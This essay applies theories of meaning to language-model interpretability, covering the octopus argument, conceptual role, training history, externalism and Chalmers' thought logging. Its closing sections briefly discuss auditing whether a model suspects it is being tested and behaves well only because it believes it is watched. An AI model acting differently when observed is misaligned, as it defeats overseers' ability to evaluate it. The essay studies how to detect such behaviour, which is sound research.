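On a second view, nothing is missing. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, but people understand both. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps larger than a house. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. So the meaning of "stamp" lies in its relations to payment, letters and delivery, and when one of those changes, the meaning of "stamp" changes with it. After the invention of credit cards, for example, nobody had to learn separately that you could buy stamps with one.

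According to what philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of an internal state depends on how it relates to other internal states. On this view, we can only work out what a model's states mean by examining those relations, not from its architecture, training data or objective. For instance, a state means "and" if it combines with the states for "true" and "false" the way "and" should.

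Piantadosi and Hill think that a model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text, much as we can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They consider this an empirical question, as does Ellie Pavlick. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises her view as a call to study the representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. On Piantadosi and Hill's account, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means, just as people who had never heard of H₂O knew part of what "water" means. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others.

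Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that conceptual role can determine the meaning of words like "and", which plausibly consists only of the inferences they allow. They object that for most other words, conceptual role only connects representations to more representations. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) likewise assumes that the meaning of an English word involves a relation to the things it picks out. It acknowledges that conceptual role theorists could reject this assumption, and no experiment on a model will settle that disagreement.

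A more practical difficulty is that, if a state's meaning is its place in a structure, the structure has to be rich enough to give the state only one place. In the Welsh food chain, two readings made every sentence true. The bounds on translation without paired examples show how much more structure might be needed to rule out wrong readings.

### Reference through training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a third view, that meaning does require a link to the world but text can provide one. They draw two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things.

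The first is a causal-informational relation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and an animal can use that information to avoid fires. A language model has no direct contact with Paris, but people with direct contact wrote its training text. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is just as indirect, and they can still think about it.

Carrying information isn't enough to make a state a representation, because every effect carries information about its cause, and a representation must be able to be wrong. The second condition is therefore that the state's history gives it the function of carrying that information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is why they have persisted, so a heart that doesn't pump is failing at its function. Similarly, if training preserved a direction because it tracked Paris, the direction misrepresents when it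 is active on a sentence about Lyon.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on text can give states functions like this. Their main argument concerns the later stages of training, when people rate a model's answers partly for factual accuracy. Accuracy depends on the world, so this training favours internal states that track the world. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more descriptions than situations, so keeping track of the situation is an efficient way to predict the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT's representation of the board, and they expect text prediction to be enough only in limited domains.

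Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and they think the same of having a body. CLIP was trained on a large number of photographs, but only to match them with captions, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything in the world. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot. The language model isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds, so having a body adds nothing to what its states refer to. A body could make a difference if the model's training did depend on the robot's success.

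An untrained model's random starting values could, by coincidence, be identical to the values of a trained model. The two models would then give the same answers to every prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the strange consequence that the untrained model's states would refer to nothing, because no history has given them a function.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) also appeals to history, but to the history of words. Suppose that Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel. The word refers to Peano because its use goes back to him through a chain of earlier speakers. If ants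 happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't refer to anyone, because it would lack that history.

This position is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the octopus argument is wrong to assume a language model's input is just shapes, since the words in it already have histories of referring to things. They don't claim to have proved that a model's own words refer, which depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community that uses them. Their argument is about the words a model produces, and a model could write "Paris" and refer to the city even if no single direction inside it referred to the city.

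Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the appeal to training history. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article appeared in 2026 and responds to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) Theories of function were developed for animals such as frogs. A frog whose fly detector fails will starve, so the frog's own interactions with the world shaped the detector. A language model is rewarded when a person approves of its text. That person is connected to the world, but the model receives only a judgement about text.

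Cojocariu adds that a state can have causes in the world without being coupled to it. A frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas no actual fire controls a model's state for "fire". Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon change how they use "outside", because going out unprotected would kill them, but the model keeps recommending a walk in the fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

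The Mars example is less damaging than it seems. Someone who knows Paris only from old guidebooks will also be out of date, and we would say this person has false beliefs about Paris, not beliefs about nothing. The point about raters is harder to answer. If people reward what they take to be true, training may favour states that track raters' beliefs about Paris rather than the facts. A researcher could look for cases where raters are mistaken and check whether the state matches their beliefs or the facts.

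### Interpreting the whole system at once

On the first three views, each state gets its meaning from a relation. On the fourth, a state means whatever it means under the best interpretation of the whole system. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits the occasion equally well. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but the question relies on a translation of "same". If the word the linguist used for "same" meant "part of the same rabbit as", the second translation would still fit. Quine concluded in 1960 that two complete translations could fit everything that speakers would ever say and still conflict. In his view, there would then be no fact about which was correct. This is a stronger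 claim than the identifiability results for small networks, which show only that several explanations pass certain tests.

Donald Davidson's "radical interpreter" also starts without knowing what people mean or what they believe, and has to work out both at the same time. If someone says "it's raining" in bright sunshine, either the words mean something else or the speaker is wrong. Davidson's rule for choosing between interpretations, the principle of charity, is to prefer those on which people are mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition for beliefs in language models has a similar role.

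Davidson's interpreter could observe only behaviour, while David Lewis's could use all the physical facts about a person. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) adapts the project to neural networks. The interpreter has to work out a network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. The evidence includes the network's weights (the strengths of its connections), activations, inputs, outputs and history, as well as relevant facts about its environment.

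Chalmers wants interpretations to identify a model's attitudes because a list of active concepts leaves out what matters most. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition isn't enough, because a model that represents a certain group being refused loans might believe this happens or have it as a goal. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

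No current method comes close to this. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, without showing how those concepts combine. With some probes, researchers can match names to countries in a short text and recover the fact that Greg lives in Italy, but only for kinds of facts they have chosen in advance. To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also allows "generalised" attitudes, which a thermostat has if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

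### Four ways to test the label "Paris"

Each view would send the researcher with the Paris direction to measure something different. The last column of the table applies each to the model that has the right weights by coincidence:

| View | What to measure | Would the direction mean Paris in the untrained copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone gives no meaning | Whether anything besides text ever connected the model with the city | No, and it doesn't in the trained model either |
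| Conceptual role | How the direction interacts with the states for "France", "Seine" and so on | Yes, because the interactions are the same |
| Function from training history | What the direction tracked that led training to preserve it | No |
| Best overall interpretation | How well the label fits everything else about the model | Only if the interpreter ignores its history |

(Davidson himself invented the human version of the untrained copy, a man whom lightning creates by chance in a swamp. He thought that the man would have no thoughts.)

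Suppose the direction is also active on sentences about Paris, Texas. As with the dog and the horse in poor light, it could represent the French city and be wrong here, or it could represent "a place called Paris" and be right both times. A conceptual role theorist would check how the direction affects later processing in the model. If it makes the model predict the Seine in a story about Texas, that supports the French-city reading. Someone who thinks history matters would check saved copies of the model from different stages of training to find out which texts strengthened the direction. If it was already useful for tracking the French city before it responded to the Texan one, its activity on Texas looks like an error. The two methods could give different answers, and someone who holds the first view would accept neither as evidence that the direction refers to a city.

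An interpreter of the whole system would also ask how the model uses the direction. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as expected if it believed the tower was there. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. The edit worked as intended on many prompts, but this failure makes it hard to say that the researchers had changed one belief.

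Externalism creates a further difficulty, since what a state refers to may depend on facts outside the model. If a distant planet had its own "Paris", identical in every way that people write about, a model trained there could have the same weights as one trained here but refer to a different city. Chalmers thinks interpreters can usually avoid this problem by using descriptions. They could describe a state as about "the clear liquid around here" instead of water, and lose little. The Paris label would become something like "the city that these texts call Paris".

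Some of these views make it easier than others to test whether a representation is a suspicion that the user is lying. The conceptual role of such a suspicion is fairly clear. It should make the model rely less on what the user says, and it should be incompatible with treating the user as honest. A researcher can test both by intervening on the representation, without knowing whether any user has lied. To test the representation's function, the researcher would need to know what training rewarded the representation for tracking, which requires a record of when users in the training data were lying. Outside auditors are unlikely to have that record.

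### Prediction without agreement on meaning

Many researchers would reply that they don't need to settle any of this. They can measure how much a direction raises the probability of "Seine", or how a model's behaviour changes when they remove it, and the results don't depend on which theory of meaning is correct. Chalmers accepts that one could in principle predict everything a system does from its algorithm alone, and that such predictions will often be better than ones based on beliefs and goals. He objects that people might be unable to follow an explanation based only on the algorithm, that it wouldn't give the system's reasons, and that it would miss general patterns. An explanation in terms of goals can cover many different sequences of calculations that lead to the same kind of action.

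The reply is convincing when the theories disagree but lead to the same predictions. The trained model and its untrained copy will behave identically, so a safety auditor can ignore whether only one of them refers to Paris. The reply is less convincing for the labels that auditors argue about most. "The model suspects a test" and "the text looks artificial" lead to different predictions about a realistic conversation in which the model has good reason to think it is being tested. Auditors need an experiment to choose between these labels, and most of that work requires no theory of reference.

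Anyone who relies on this reply also has to limit what they claim about their results. An auditor could say that removing a direction raised the rate of harmful actions, and by how much. But to say that the model had behaved well because it believed it was being watched, the auditor would need some view of what makes a state a belief and what makes that belief about being watched.
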